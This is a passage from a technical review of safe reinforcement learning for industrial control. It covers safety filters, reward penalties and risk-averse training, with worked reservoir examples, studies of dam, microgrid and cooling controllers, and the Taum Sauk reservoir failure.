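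This filter needs a model of the next state, bounds on the disturbance and an $h$ for which some permitted action always satisfies the condition. Finding such an $h$ takes most of the effort. Storage minus 20, for example, is not suitable during the drought. If the controller always releases as much as the filter permits, the limit falls from 11 to 9.8, 8.8, 8.1 and then 7.5, so on the fifth day the town can't get its 8 units.

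A predictive filter checks whether the plant can still be kept within its limits after the proposed action. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* defines an action as safe if it satisfies the limits now and some fallback policy would then satisfy them in every state the plant could reach. Suppose the engineer wants to be ready for ten dry days. The town needs 8 units a day and the inflow is 5, so the reservoir loses 3 units a day. Working backwards from the minimum of 20, storage must be at least 23 at the start of the last dry day, 26 the day before, and 50 at the start of the first. With 50 in storage, today's release may not exceed 8.

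Repeating this calculation each morning can leave the filter with no safe release. After one dry day, storage is 47, which is too low for any release to be safe over ten more dry days, even though the filter approved yesterday's release. Predictive filters therefore add a terminal condition, which requires the plan to end in a state that the fallback policy can maintain indefinitely. Suppose the town can manage on 5 units a day after ten days' notice. The fallback plan is to give notice today, release 8 for ten days and release 5 from then on, which ends with storage steady at 20. If the filter can't find a new plan tomorrow, it can continue with this one.

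The engineer also has to account for every credible disturbance, not only the worst constant one. For a linear model with disturbances in a range with flat sides, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* simulates only the corners of the range, because all other outcomes lie between the outcomes at the corners. For non-linear plants, the calculation is harder and can take much longer.

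Another way is to calculate a robust control invariant set in advance. From any state in such a set, some action keeps the plant inside the set under any disturbance within given bounds. The filter then needs to look only one step ahead, because if the next state is in the set, a safe action will be available from there too. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) use such sets for several simulated plants in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They represent the sets as zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides, so that a computer can quickly check whether all the possible next states fit inside.

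They also assume that the safe action set is convex, meaning that any action between two safe ones is safe too. Otherwise, several safe actions may be equally close to the proposed one. If a turbine vibrates dangerously at releases between 25 and 35, a proposed release of 30 is equally close to both ends of the forbidden range, and a tiny rounding difference determines which end is chosen. Designers often use a convex set that fits inside the true one, which here would mean excluding the safe releases on one side of the range.

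### Random policies confined to safe actions

When checking an action requires solving a planning problem, truncation becomes expensive, because every rejected draw needs its own check. The learning algorithm also has to know how the probability of drawing a safe action changes with the policy's parameters, which usually requires many more checks. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* puts the randomness into the planning problem instead. The controller chooses its plan $u$ by solving

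$$\min_u \; \Phi(u, s, \theta) + d^\top u_0 \quad \text{subject to the safety limits},$$

where $\Phi$ is the planning cost, $u_0$ is the first action in the plan and $d$ is a random vector. The random term makes some first actions temporarily cheaper, but the solution always satisfies the limits. For example, if $\Phi$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u_0 - 30)^2$ and $d$ is −3, the release is 33. If $d$ is −9, the best release without limits would be 39, and the solver returns 35.

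This again concentrates probability at exactly 35, which makes the training signal hard to calculate. Adding a barrier term to the planning objective fixes this by imposing a penalty that rises steeply near the limits, so the actions spread out just inside them. If the barrier is very weak, the actions pile up again, but a stronger barrier keeps the policy further from the limits and reduces performance somewhat.

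Learning can also change the safe set, because the trained parameters include the planning model. The method therefore restricts each training update so that the model's range of disturbances still covers every transition in the data. In a simulated linear system with two state variables, the controller improved its performance without breaking the limits. Its model did not converge to the true dynamics, because training adjusted the model to improve performance rather than predictions. This means the parameters of such a controller are not reliable measurements of the plant.

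### Putting the remaining budget in the state

To limit a running total, Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues do, and lowers it whenever a cost occurs. If the budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the usual reward. This is meant to keep the total cost within the limit with probability 1. The method needs no model of the plant, only training runs and a record of the costs so far.

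Sauté RL does not check actions before they reach the plant, so its safety depends on how well the policy has learned and on the size of the penalty. If a release adds 40 to the reward and has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, the penalty must exceed 4,000 before training discourages that release. Access to the remaining budget did not make the controller tail-safe in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that each action requires. The controller could use this to filter actions before they reach the plant, rejecting any that require more than the remaining budget.

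### What a filter does to training

A filter can keep a learner safe while it explores, but it can also hide the consequences of bad proposals. If the limit is 35, proposals of 36, 40 and 60 all lead to a release of 35 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that 36 was nearly right and 60 was far off. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two arrangements.

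In one arrangement, the filter is part of the environment. If the learner proposes 40 and the filter reduces it to 35, the learner's critic assigns the result to 40. A perfect critic would give the same value to every proposal above 35, so it would have no slope there to guide the policy back. The errors in a real critic may leave enough slope for the policy to keep moving.

In the other arrangement, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates only safe releases, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the release. When the proposal is above 35, changing it has no effect because the filter still returns 35, so the training signal is zero however accurate the critic is. With several controls, the filter removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary, but it can remove more at a corner where several limits meet.

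Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both arrangements. Every training update is also identical for some algorithms that use random policies and learn the values of states instead of actions. The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, whose updates rely on the critic's slope.

A common remedy, when the filter is part of the environment, is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

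$$r' = r - w\,\|a - a_{\text{safe}}\|^2.$$

With $w$ at 0.1, the penalty is 2.5 for a proposal of 40 and 62.5 for a proposal of 60, which pushes the learner towards 35. When the filter is part of the policy, designers usually add the squared distance directly to the training objective. This term can move a proposal only as far as the boundary, and it doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose adding a second critic that estimates all future penalties. This critic can also steer the policy away from states where the filter will have to intervene.

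They tested deterministic policies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return over seven training runs, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
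|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, this approach matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results overstates how well all the remedies work, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 in navigation, for example. Training with the filter in the policy also took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

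The remedies do not always help. With a random policy on the navigation task, the untreated controller had a return of −19.5, and every remedy lowered it. The best routes in that task run close to the obstacles, so a penalty for approaching the limit also discourages the best routes.

For an operator, the number of corrections may matter as much as the return, because a policy that needs constant correction is safe only as long as the filter works. On the quadrotor task, the deterministic policy with the filter in the environment needed about 194 corrections per test episode, compared with 46 under the heaviest penalty. In the building, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated the corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. An operator might accept that lower return for a controller that rarely depends on the filter.

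### Blending a safe controller with a learned one

Instead of correcting the learned controller, a designer can mix its action with that of a conventional controller. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead under explicit safety limits, and combine the two actions as

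$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{learned}}.$$

The weight $\beta$ starts close to 1 in every state, so the conventional controller has nearly full control. A separate network then adjusts $\beta$ in each state to increase the estimated return. Frequently visited states influence these adjustments more, so the learned controller should gain control sooner where it has more experience.

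The blend does not guarantee that each action is safe. Suppose the conventional controller proposes a release of 20 and the learned one proposes 45. At a $\beta$ of 0.9 the blended release is 22.5, but at any $\beta$ below 0.4 it exceeds the limit of 35. The rule that adjusts $\beta$ depends on the estimated return, not the limit. If the learned policy converges to the unique best one, $\beta$ falls to zero and the conventional controller has no influence.

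Tian and colleagues prove that a $\beta$ close to 1 keeps the expected return close to that of the conventional controller. The bound applies to average return, not violations, and it grows with the number of states and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. Their stronger evidence comes from simulated critical systems, where they report that the method stayed safe throughout training even when the parameters of the conventional controller's model were off by more than 60 per cent. This is encouraging for plants with poor models, but the result may not carry over to a different plant because the controller's planning limits contain no explicit margin for such errors. Putting a filter after the blend would restore a check on each action.

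### When the filter is wrong

A filter can enforce a limit only if its model and sensors represent the plant correctly. If the gates deliver 10 per cent more water than commanded, a permitted release of 35 becomes 38.5, and storage can fall to 16.5. If the level gauge reads 3 units too high, storage can fall to 17. The engineer can allow for known errors of this size by lowering the release limit. A gauge that sticks at 50 is worse, because the filter will permit 35 again the next day, when only 25 units are available, and the reservoir will run dry. The filter needs an independent sensor, or at least a check that the readings agree with the recorded releases.

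The bounds on inflow are also estimates. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* acknowledges that with finite data, the probability of safety is less than 1. Suppose an engineer sets the lowest credible inflow to the lowest value in 1,000 days of records. Even if the days are independent and the climate is stable, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one day in the next ten years will have a lower inflow. Such a day causes a violation only if the release is close to the limit at the time, but projection makes releases close to the limit more likely.

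Wider bounds can leave the filter with no safe action. If the credible inflow ranges from 5 to 90 instead of 5 to 40, the release from a storage of 50 must be at least 40 to prevent an overflow and at most 35 to protect the minimum level. No release meets both limits, so the projection has no solution. Markgraf and colleagues define their filter only for states that have a safe action, and the formula of Dalal and colleagues assumes that one exists. The designer has to decide in advance what the controller should do when there is none, for example whether to risk a low reservoir to prevent an overflow. Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which a conservative backup controller takes over near the limits. This works only if the backup controller takes over while it still has a safe action.

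Even a correct filter with a long horizon can allow a slow disaster if the state does not include the harm. Every release might stay below 35 while the current wears away the river bank under the town's flood wall, because a limit on each day's release does not limit the total erosion. The engineer would have to measure the erosion, add it to the state and set a limit on it. The filter could then reduce the releases before the wall became unstable.

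## Results from reservoirs and dams

Learned controllers have done well on average in simulated reservoirs. But the simulators leave out much of the harm that a bad release could do at a real dam, and few of the studies measure performance in the worst years. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary operation than about disasters.

### How the models handle water and gates

Most reservoir models extend the simple water balance. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, model Folsom Reservoir, which supplies the Sacramento area in California and protects it from floods. In the notation used so far, their equation is

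$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w_t - e_t - a_t - z_t,$$

where $e$ is evaporation and $z$ is spill, the water that the reservoir has no room for. The model also keeps storage and releases within set limits.

A controller can request a release that the dam can't deliver. In *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems*, Kergus, Formentin and colleagues (2020) therefore separate the requested release from the actual one in their model of the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam. The actual release always falls between the flow with every gate closed and the flow with every gate open. These bounds exclude physically impossible releases but don't ensure safety, because the model still carries out a request to open every gate.

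Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, a collection of simulated control tasks, include a model of Lake Como in Italy called DamEnv. The controller chooses a release once a day, and the simulator recalculates the permitted range every hour. If the lake's level is $l$ metres on the local gauge, the largest possible release in cubic metres a second is

$$q_{\max}(l) = \begin{cases} 0 & l \le -0.5, \\ 1488.1\,l + 744.05 & -0.5 < l \le -0.4, \\ 33.37\,(l+2.5)^{2.015} & l > -0.4. \end{cases}$$

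At the starting level of 0.35 metres, DamEnv limits the release to about 275. If the controller draws a release of 1,000, the simulator delivers 275, and the lake falls by about 15 centimetres over a full day without inflow. The controller would have to repeat the mistake for about six days to bring the lake close to its minimum. Above 1.25 metres, the smallest permitted release equals the largest, so the controller has no influence. No single draw can drain the lake, so DamEnv can't test the argument that one random draw could drain a reservoir.

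At Folsom, a different limit protects the city. The model's release limits depend on the safe downstream flow, which is about 3,700 cubic metres a second. The spillway gates can pass 16,100. If the controller's range stops at the safe flow, even a random policy can't choose to open the gates fully. It could still empty the reservoir, since a full Folsom would last less than four days at that rate, but this would count in the model as a water shortage instead of a flood.

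The monthly time step in the Folsom model also averages out short storms. Suppose 5,000 cubic metres a second flow into the reservoir for three days and 100 for the other 27. The monthly average is 590, far below the safe limit for releases. But during those three days, the operator needs about 0.34 cubic kilometres of free space to keep releases within that limit. A monthly model can't show that the city floods if the reservoir is too full when the storm arrives.

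The last model covers a chain of reservoirs. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Bo, Huang and Lu, 2026) uses reflecting boundaries, which push the water level back whenever it reaches its upper or lower limit. The model does this by removing excess water or adding missing water, without accounting for where the water goes or comes from.

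| Model | Time step | Impossible releases | Cost of too much water | Cost of too little water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folsom | One month | Limits on release and storage | Heavy penalty for spill above the safe flow | Square of the shortage |
| Lake Como | One day, with hourly limits | Clipped to the possible range | 1 whenever the level is above a threshold | Size of the shortage, plus 1 whenever the level is below a threshold |
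| Hoa Binh | One day | Clipped to the possible range | Square of the river's height above 9.5 metres in Hanoi | None, but power production is an objective |
| Reservoir chain | A hundredth of a run | Level pushed back inside its limits | Penalty that rises towards the upper limit | Penalty that rises towards the lower limit |

The flood penalty formulas also affect what the controller learns about severe floods. In the Hoa Binh model, one day with the river 3 metres above the threshold is penalised as much as nine days at 1 metre above it. In DamEnv, the penalty is the same whether the level is 1 centimetre or 1 metre above the threshold, so once an overflow is unavoidable, the penalty gives the controller no reason to keep it small.

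Salaorni and colleagues avoid this in another of their tasks, a town's water network. The overflow penalty starts when a tank is 90 per cent full and rises steadily to 1 when it is full, so the controller is penalised before any water is lost.

### Deterministic policies for a simple dam

Hayes and colleagues simulate a dam with one state, the amount of water it holds, and one action, the amount it releases. Average inflow is too low to meet demand. Storing more water helps meet future demand but raises the risk of flooding upstream.

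Their algorithm, multi-objective natural evolution strategies (MONES), searches for a range of compromises between the two objectives. The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and each weight has its own Gaussian distribution. In each of 30 rounds, the algorithm draws 50 sets of weights, runs each policy 10 times, and scores its average results. It then adjusts the distributions so that later draws produce good and varied compromises.

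The method chooses policy weights at random, as with parameter noise, but each resulting policy is deterministic. The randomness ends when someone picks one policy to put into service.

After training, 48 of the 50 policies came reasonably close to the best compromises found. Hayes and colleagues also trained a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times, with different weights on flooding and demand each time. Most of those policies clustered around a single compromise. MONES found a wider range of compromises in one training run of 15,000 simulations, compared with 450,000 simulations for the 30 single-objective runs.

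This shows that deterministic policies can offer a government a real choice of trade-offs, but not that they avoid catastrophes. The experiment's two objectives cover upstream flooding and unmet demand, so it doesn't represent the town below the dam. Hayes and colleagues also judged each policy by its average over ten runs, too few to reveal a rare disaster.

### Four algorithms at Folsom

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi compared deterministic and random policies more directly by training four controllers for Folsom. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 train deterministic policies and add noise to the actions during training. DDPG tends to overestimate how good an action is, so TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The other two use the 2018 and 2019 versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a random policy with an entropy bonus.

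The controllers received only the month and the amount of water in storage as inputs, so they couldn't react to recent inflow or snowpack. The reward was the power generated, minus the square of the water shortage, minus the penalties. Squaring makes the controller spread shortages out, since ten months with a shortage of 1 unit each reduce the reward by 10, while one month with a shortage of 10 units reduces it by 100.

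Training used 65 years of records, from 1955 to 2020, and 100 years of artificial inflows based on them. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes of 780 months. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi then ran the policies on the historical record and compared them with past operation and with a standard rule that meets as much of the current demand as possible.

| Policy | Demand met | Average shortage in a short month | Worst year's shortage | Power a year (GWh) | Total reward |
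|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 91% | 40% | 76% | 684 | −556,289 |
| TD3 | 91% | 35% | 62% | 706 | −459,503 |
| SAC, 2018 | 91% | 34% | 63% | 709 | −426,409 |
| SAC, 2019 | 91% | 29% | 66% | 702 | −426,077 |
| Standard rule | 97% | 63% | 71% | 700 | – |
| Past operation | 90% | 31% | 70% | 691 | – |

Multiplying the study's vulnerability index by 780 gives the average shortage as a percentage of an average month's demand. The worst year's shortage is a percentage of annual demand.

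The standard rule met the most demand overall, but its shortages were about twice as severe as those under the 2019 version of SAC. The rule saves only the water left after meeting current demand, while the learned controllers release less in dry years to keep some in reserve.

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi conclude that random policies with an entropy bonus are a promising way to make operation more robust. Both versions of SAC did lose about 7 per cent less reward than TD3. However, TD3 had the mildest worst year and DDPG the most severe, although both train deterministic policies. The gap between them is much larger than the gap between TD3 and SAC, so the choice between deterministic and random policies can't explain most of the variation in the worst year.

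It is also unclear whether the SAC policies still chose releases at random in the final comparison. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi describe SAC as using the mean action at evaluation, but they also attribute the larger swings in its releases to random exploration. If the tests used the mean action, the result supports training with noise and switching it off afterwards, but is no evidence for leaving a controller random in service.

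Several features of the experiment limit what an operator can conclude from it. The test years were also training years, so the policies may do worse in new weather. Each result is the best of the last ten training rounds, and the table gives no range across repeated training runs. SAC also used higher learning rates than the other algorithms, which may account for some of its advantage.

The worst year's shortage is a tail measure. With 65 equally likely years, it equals the CVaR for an $\alpha$ of 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent. But it depends on a single year. All four of the study's performance criteria measure shortages, so none measures how often or how badly the city would have flooded.

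### Overflows at Lake Como

Salaorni and colleagues trained their Lake Como controller on the first 52 years of a 65-year daily record (1946 to 2010) and tested it on the last 13. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a stochastic policy through small updates. Training lasted 200,000 steps, or about ten passes through the 52 years.

The reward penalized each request for an impossible release by a weight times the squared difference between the requested and actual release. Like the penalties for filtered actions, this penalty lets the learner distinguish a request slightly above the limit from one far above it.

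Salaorni and colleagues compared PPO with four simple rules. One chose releases at random, one always requested the middle of the range, one always requested the maximum, and one followed a moving average of past demand. PPO had the highest average return, and its return varied little from year to year. They also report that PPO prevented overflows much more effectively than the simple rules, but their appendix on the dam experiment gives no overflow counts.

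These rules are easy to beat because always requesting the maximum wastes water and the moving average ignores the level of the lake. The human operators' decisions, which can be reconstructed from the records, would have been a stronger comparison. Salaorni and colleagues suggest using those decisions to train controllers by imitation.

The paper doesn't report whether PPO sampled its test releases from the policy's distribution or used the mean, so the experiment can't show which is safer. It also doesn't report a tail measure, and thirteen years would be too few to estimate one precisely. Even if PPO had prevented every overflow in those years, and the years were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its yearly chance of an overflow would be about 21 per cent.

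Salaorni and colleagues list currency trading, but not the dam, as a task suitable for testing risk-averse learning. They justify such methods on the grounds that large losses can have serious consequences, which is at least as true of floods. A researcher could use DamEnv to test risk-averse learning after replacing the flat overflow penalty with one that grows with the depth of the water.

### Chains of reservoirs

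Bo and colleagues train deterministic policies for one, two and five reservoirs. Their method uses the fact that the value of the state, plotted against the water level, must be flat at a reflecting boundary. If a reservoir is full and excess water disappears, one more drop makes no difference to the future, so the curve is flat at the upper limit. The same reasoning applies at the lower limit.

An ordinary critic has to learn from data that the value function is flat at the water-level limits. Bo and colleagues compare it with two critics that have this information built in. The first is penalized during training if its value estimate slopes at a limit. The second receives the water level only through cosine functions, which are flat at both limits, so its estimate can't slope there.

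The exact solution for one reservoir is known. The controller should release water at the maximum rate when the level is above target and retain it at the maximum rate when the level is below. Training ran for 3,000 episodes with noise added to the actions, and returns were measured without noise every 50 episodes over 100 simulated runs. Training with the ordinary critic also led to roughly the right policy, but it fluctuated more. The built-in information did not always help, since the policy sometimes became stuck near the limits for long periods, especially with the cosine functions.

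The exact solution is a deterministic policy, and it can be abrupt. The gates open as far as the controller is allowed if the level is a millimetre above target, and close as far as it is allowed if the level is a millimetre below, so a tiny gauge error can reverse the decision. The models with two and five reservoirs add a small penalty for large releases, which favours a gentler response.

In the two-reservoir chain, 65 per cent of the water released upstream enters the lower reservoir. Bo and colleagues trained each version for 4,000 episodes and compared the learned policies with an approximate numerical solution. The policies broadly matched the solution, and more closely when the built-in information was used. With five reservoirs, the two improved critics learned faster and more steadily than the ordinary one and reached slightly higher final returns. For both chains, Bo and colleagues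 report returns during training and the shapes of the learned policies, but no tail measure.

They also bound the difference in expected return between the noisy policy in training and the noiseless one in continuous operation:

$$|J_{\text{noisy}} - J_{\text{noiseless}}| \le C\big(\sqrt{\Delta t} + \sigma\big),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving the noise halves its part of the bound, but halving the other part requires decisions four times as often. The proof assumes that the policy changes smoothly with the water level. The exact solution for one reservoir violates this assumption because it jumps at the target, and the closer a trained policy comes to that jump, the larger $C$ may need to be.

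The model applies only a moderate penalty for reaching a limit. In the two-reservoir version, the penalty is about 1.2 per unit of time for a reservoir at its upper limit, compared with 0.26 for one halfway between the target and the limit. These figures exclude the penalties for releases and for imbalance between the reservoirs. The model doesn't penalize the loss of the water that disappears, so a controller that lets a little water over the top of a dam would score almost as well as one that never does.

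### A learned rule under a planner

Kergus and colleagues give learning a smaller role at the Hoa Binh dam, which helps protect Hanoi. Their learned controller is a feedback rule with only three fitted parameters. It sets the release from the difference between actual and target storage. A second controller chooses the target by planning ahead and enforces limits on the release.

The rule was fitted to an ideal year, calculated from 1962–1969 records as if the operator had known all future inflows. The system was tested under different conditions using records from 2007 and 2008. In simulation, it performed better than stochastic dynamic programming, the traditional method of planning releases under uncertain inflows.

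Both controllers are deterministic, and an engineer can inspect three parameters far more easily than a neural network. The measures of success are average power production and average squared flood height. Squaring the height gives extra weight to severe floods but doesn't limit them.

### Evidence about rare floods

None of these studies trains a controller under a CVaR limit. Reservoir studies from 2025 and 2026 that do so are hard to find, as are reports of a learned controller operating a real dam. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi describe limited use by practitioners as an unresolved problem for most reservoir methods, and attribute it partly to operators finding black-box recommendations hard to understand and justify.

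Computing time isn't the main obstacle to measuring tail risk. Simulating one year in DamEnv takes 0.045 seconds on an ordinary laptop chip, so in less than 25 minutes an engineer could run the 30,000 years needed to check for a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk.

It is hard to get 30,000 realistic years from 65 years of records, because replaying the same years adds no new weather. The generator that Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi use can produce inflows beyond the recorded range while preserving how one month's inflow relates to the next. But the most extreme artificial floods depend on the generator's assumptions, which no one can confirm from the records. An engineer could repeat the test with several generators and report the range of results.

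### Taum Sauk

A controller that handles every storm correctly can still fail if its water-level reading is wrong. On 14 December 2005, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri overflowed while automatic controls were filling it. The water eroded the embankment until it collapsed, and roughly five million cubic metres ran down the mountain. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and swept away his family, all of whom survived.

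Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses such plants in the United States, reported in 2006 that the pipes holding the water-level sensors had come loose, so the sensors gave readings below the true level. The controls kept pumping because the reservoir appeared to have room. Backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water could flow over it without triggering them.

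The controls followed fixed logic, with no learned policy or random draw. If a rule stops the pumps at a reading of 30 metres and the sensor reads 1 metre too low, the pumps fill the reservoir to 31 metres every time. Determinism would help an investigator reproduce this error but would not prevent it.

A second sensor wouldn't necessarily have been enough. The backup probes took a separate measurement, but someone still had to check their height against the actual wall. Comparing the level readings with the volume of water pumped could also have exposed the error.

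The learned controllers in this section would not have been trained on such a fault, because their simulators supply the true water level. The reflecting boundary of Bo and colleagues would also hide the consequences. It would hold the reservoir at its limit and remove the excess, whereas the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk had no spillway to carry excess water away safely. A test of this kind of accident would need a simulator with gauges that drift and stick, and a wall that collapses when water runs over it and stays collapsed for the rest of the run.

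## Power grids and cooling plants, and the rules for putting controllers into service

Learned controllers have run real cooling plants since at least 2018. Most studies of learned control for power grids, and most for reservoirs, still use simulations. Operators of live plants have relied mainly on checks and fallbacks outside the learned policy, and regulators and standards bodies ask for similar safeguards.

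### Scheduling three microgrids

A microgrid is a local electricity network with its own generators that can also trade with the main grid. In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated three neighbouring microgrids, each with solar panels, a small gas turbine, a battery and homes. Every hour for a week, each microgrid's controller sets its battery and turbine, and the main grid covers the difference. Together, the three can buy at most 900 kilowatts. If they need more, some homes lose power, which engineers call load shedding.

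The tail cost is the total energy cut off over the week, and α is 10 per cent (a confidence level of 0.9 in the paper). The reward also deducts 10 yuan for each kilowatt-hour cut off, at least eight times the price of grid power, so even the controllers trained on average cost were penalised heavily for power cuts.

| Method | Training target | Cost of the week (yuan) | Load-shedding risk (kWh) |
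|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Average | 174,817 | 687 |
| MAPPO | Average | 173,537 | 471 |
| R-MAPPO | Worst 10% | 178,235 | 69 |
| RRL-SM | Worst 10% | 176,677 | 73 |
| RRL-SM | Worst 50% | 175,953 | 163 |

MAPPO is a version of PPO for several controllers. R-MAPPO adds the tail measure, and RRL-SM, the full method, also gives the controllers a shared memory. Compared with MAPPO, RRL-SM reduced the tail risk by 84.5 per cent and raised the cost by 1.8 per cent. The power cuts in the tail fell from about 0.2 to 0.03 per cent of the three microgrids' consumption, which is about 239,000 kilowatt-hours a week.

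The controllers achieved this by charging batteries at midday and running the turbines earlier than was cheapest, to prepare for the evening peak. The controller that targeted the worst half of outcomes instead saved fuel in the afternoon by running a turbine at lower power. A turbine's output can rise by only 100 kilowatts an hour, so it couldn't catch up when demand peaked. Each hourly action was within the turbine's limits, but together they made a shortage likely, much as a permitted release can leave a reservoir short of water in a drought.

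Training several controllers on a shared tail is harder than training them on a shared average, because tails don't add up. Suppose each microgrid independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 kilowatt-hours. The CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is 100 for each, but only 129 for all three together. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate 32 quantiles of each microgrid's future reward and combine them level by level:

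$$\theta(s,\omega) = \sum_i k_i(s)\,\theta_i(o_i,\omega).$$

Here $\theta_i(o_i,\omega)$ is the quantile at level $\omega$ for microgrid $i$, given what its controller observes, and $k_i(s)$ is a learned weight. Combining quantiles at the same level means assuming that the microgrids have their worst weeks at the same time. This is reasonable if the same clouds cover all three but too pessimistic if their bad weeks are unrelated, although the learned weights can partly compensate.

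The test covers little of the tail. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios from ten weeks of data, then used clustering to reduce them to 20 for training and 20 for testing. Clustering keeps typical scenarios, so it tends to remove the most extreme ones. With 20 equally likely test weeks, the worst 10 per cent is two weeks. Their CVaR formula can pair each of 20 solar profiles with each of 20 demand profiles, but all 400 combinations would still come from 40 profiles. They also don't state what fraction of outcomes they used to measure risk for QMIX and MAPPO. If the last row averages the worst half of weeks, it isn't comparable with the rows for the worst tenth.

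The paper's convergence proof doesn't cover tail risk either, so the evidence that the method reduces it comes from the simulation. The proof treats the tail estimate as a baseline, a quantity that algorithms subtract to reduce noise without changing the average update. Its conclusion is that training reaches a local optimum of the expected return. In the actual algorithm, the tail estimate also replaces part of the future reward, which may explain why the risk fell.

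During training, each controller draws its actions from a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the controllers still chose actions randomly in the final test, so the study can't show whether removing the randomness would have changed the risk.

### A frequency controller with stability built in

Some grid controllers have a hard requirement built into their structure. If a power station fails, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz, and other equipment must add power within seconds. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, trained neural networks to make this correction.

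Each network receives the local frequency deviation and sets the correction. The network's design guarantees that the correction is zero when the deviation is zero and never gets weaker as the deviation grows. Cui and colleagues prove that any controller of this shape keeps their grid model stable after a small enough disturbance. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that the controller can't increase. Training searches only among controllers of this shape, so even a poorly trained one is stable in the model. Cui and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a standard model of the New England grid.

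The proof relies on the policy being deterministic, because a controller that added random noise to its output would push power into or out of the grid even at the correct frequency. But the guarantee comes from how the controller's output changes with frequency, because a deterministic controller that reduced power when the frequency fell would make the failure worse every time.

### Cooling in live use

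Data-centre cooling uses a lot of electricity, and sensors already record most of the data a controller needs. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a 2018 post by DeepMind and Google, describes a system that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the safety constraints.

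Two separate systems check the settings. The learned system, which runs in the cloud, compares them with a list of limits that the data centre's operators wrote. The local control system then checks them against its own limits before applying them. The learned system also rejects settings if it has little confidence in its predictions. ORAC does the opposite during training, favouring unfamiliar actions in order to learn about them.

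The fallback is the conventional set of rules that ran the plant before. The plant can return to it automatically, and operators can switch to it at any time. DeepMind and Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than they might have, accepting smaller savings in exchange for more reliability. Energy savings rose from about 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent after several months.

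*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google system, which was tested in a working data centre. It changed fan speeds and water valves in small random steps, but kept each setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. A few hours of this data were enough to fit a simple model of the server floor. The controller then used the model to plan its actions, and cooled the servers more efficiently than the existing controllers had.

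The controller in this real plant acted at random within set limits. The limits mattered more than the randomness, and a poor setting did little harm because a server floor warms gradually and the controller can correct the setting a moment later. The result doesn't apply to a dam whose permitted range includes full opening.

Later work extended the approach to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two commercial facilities, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. All three accounts come from people who built or ran the systems, and their headline results are average savings. These results are good evidence that learned control can work in service, but they don't establish how often a rare failure would occur.

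### Protection in training and in service

Unlike the cooling systems, much benchmark research depends on a well-trained policy to keep the plant within its limits. Hao and colleagues, for example, adjust each training update so that it doesn't trade safety for reward. They prove that when the two goals conflict, the adjusted update increases the reward and reduces a measure of future risk. In an emergency-braking test, the trained controller stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated, and its performance averaged 1.05 per cent below the optimum.

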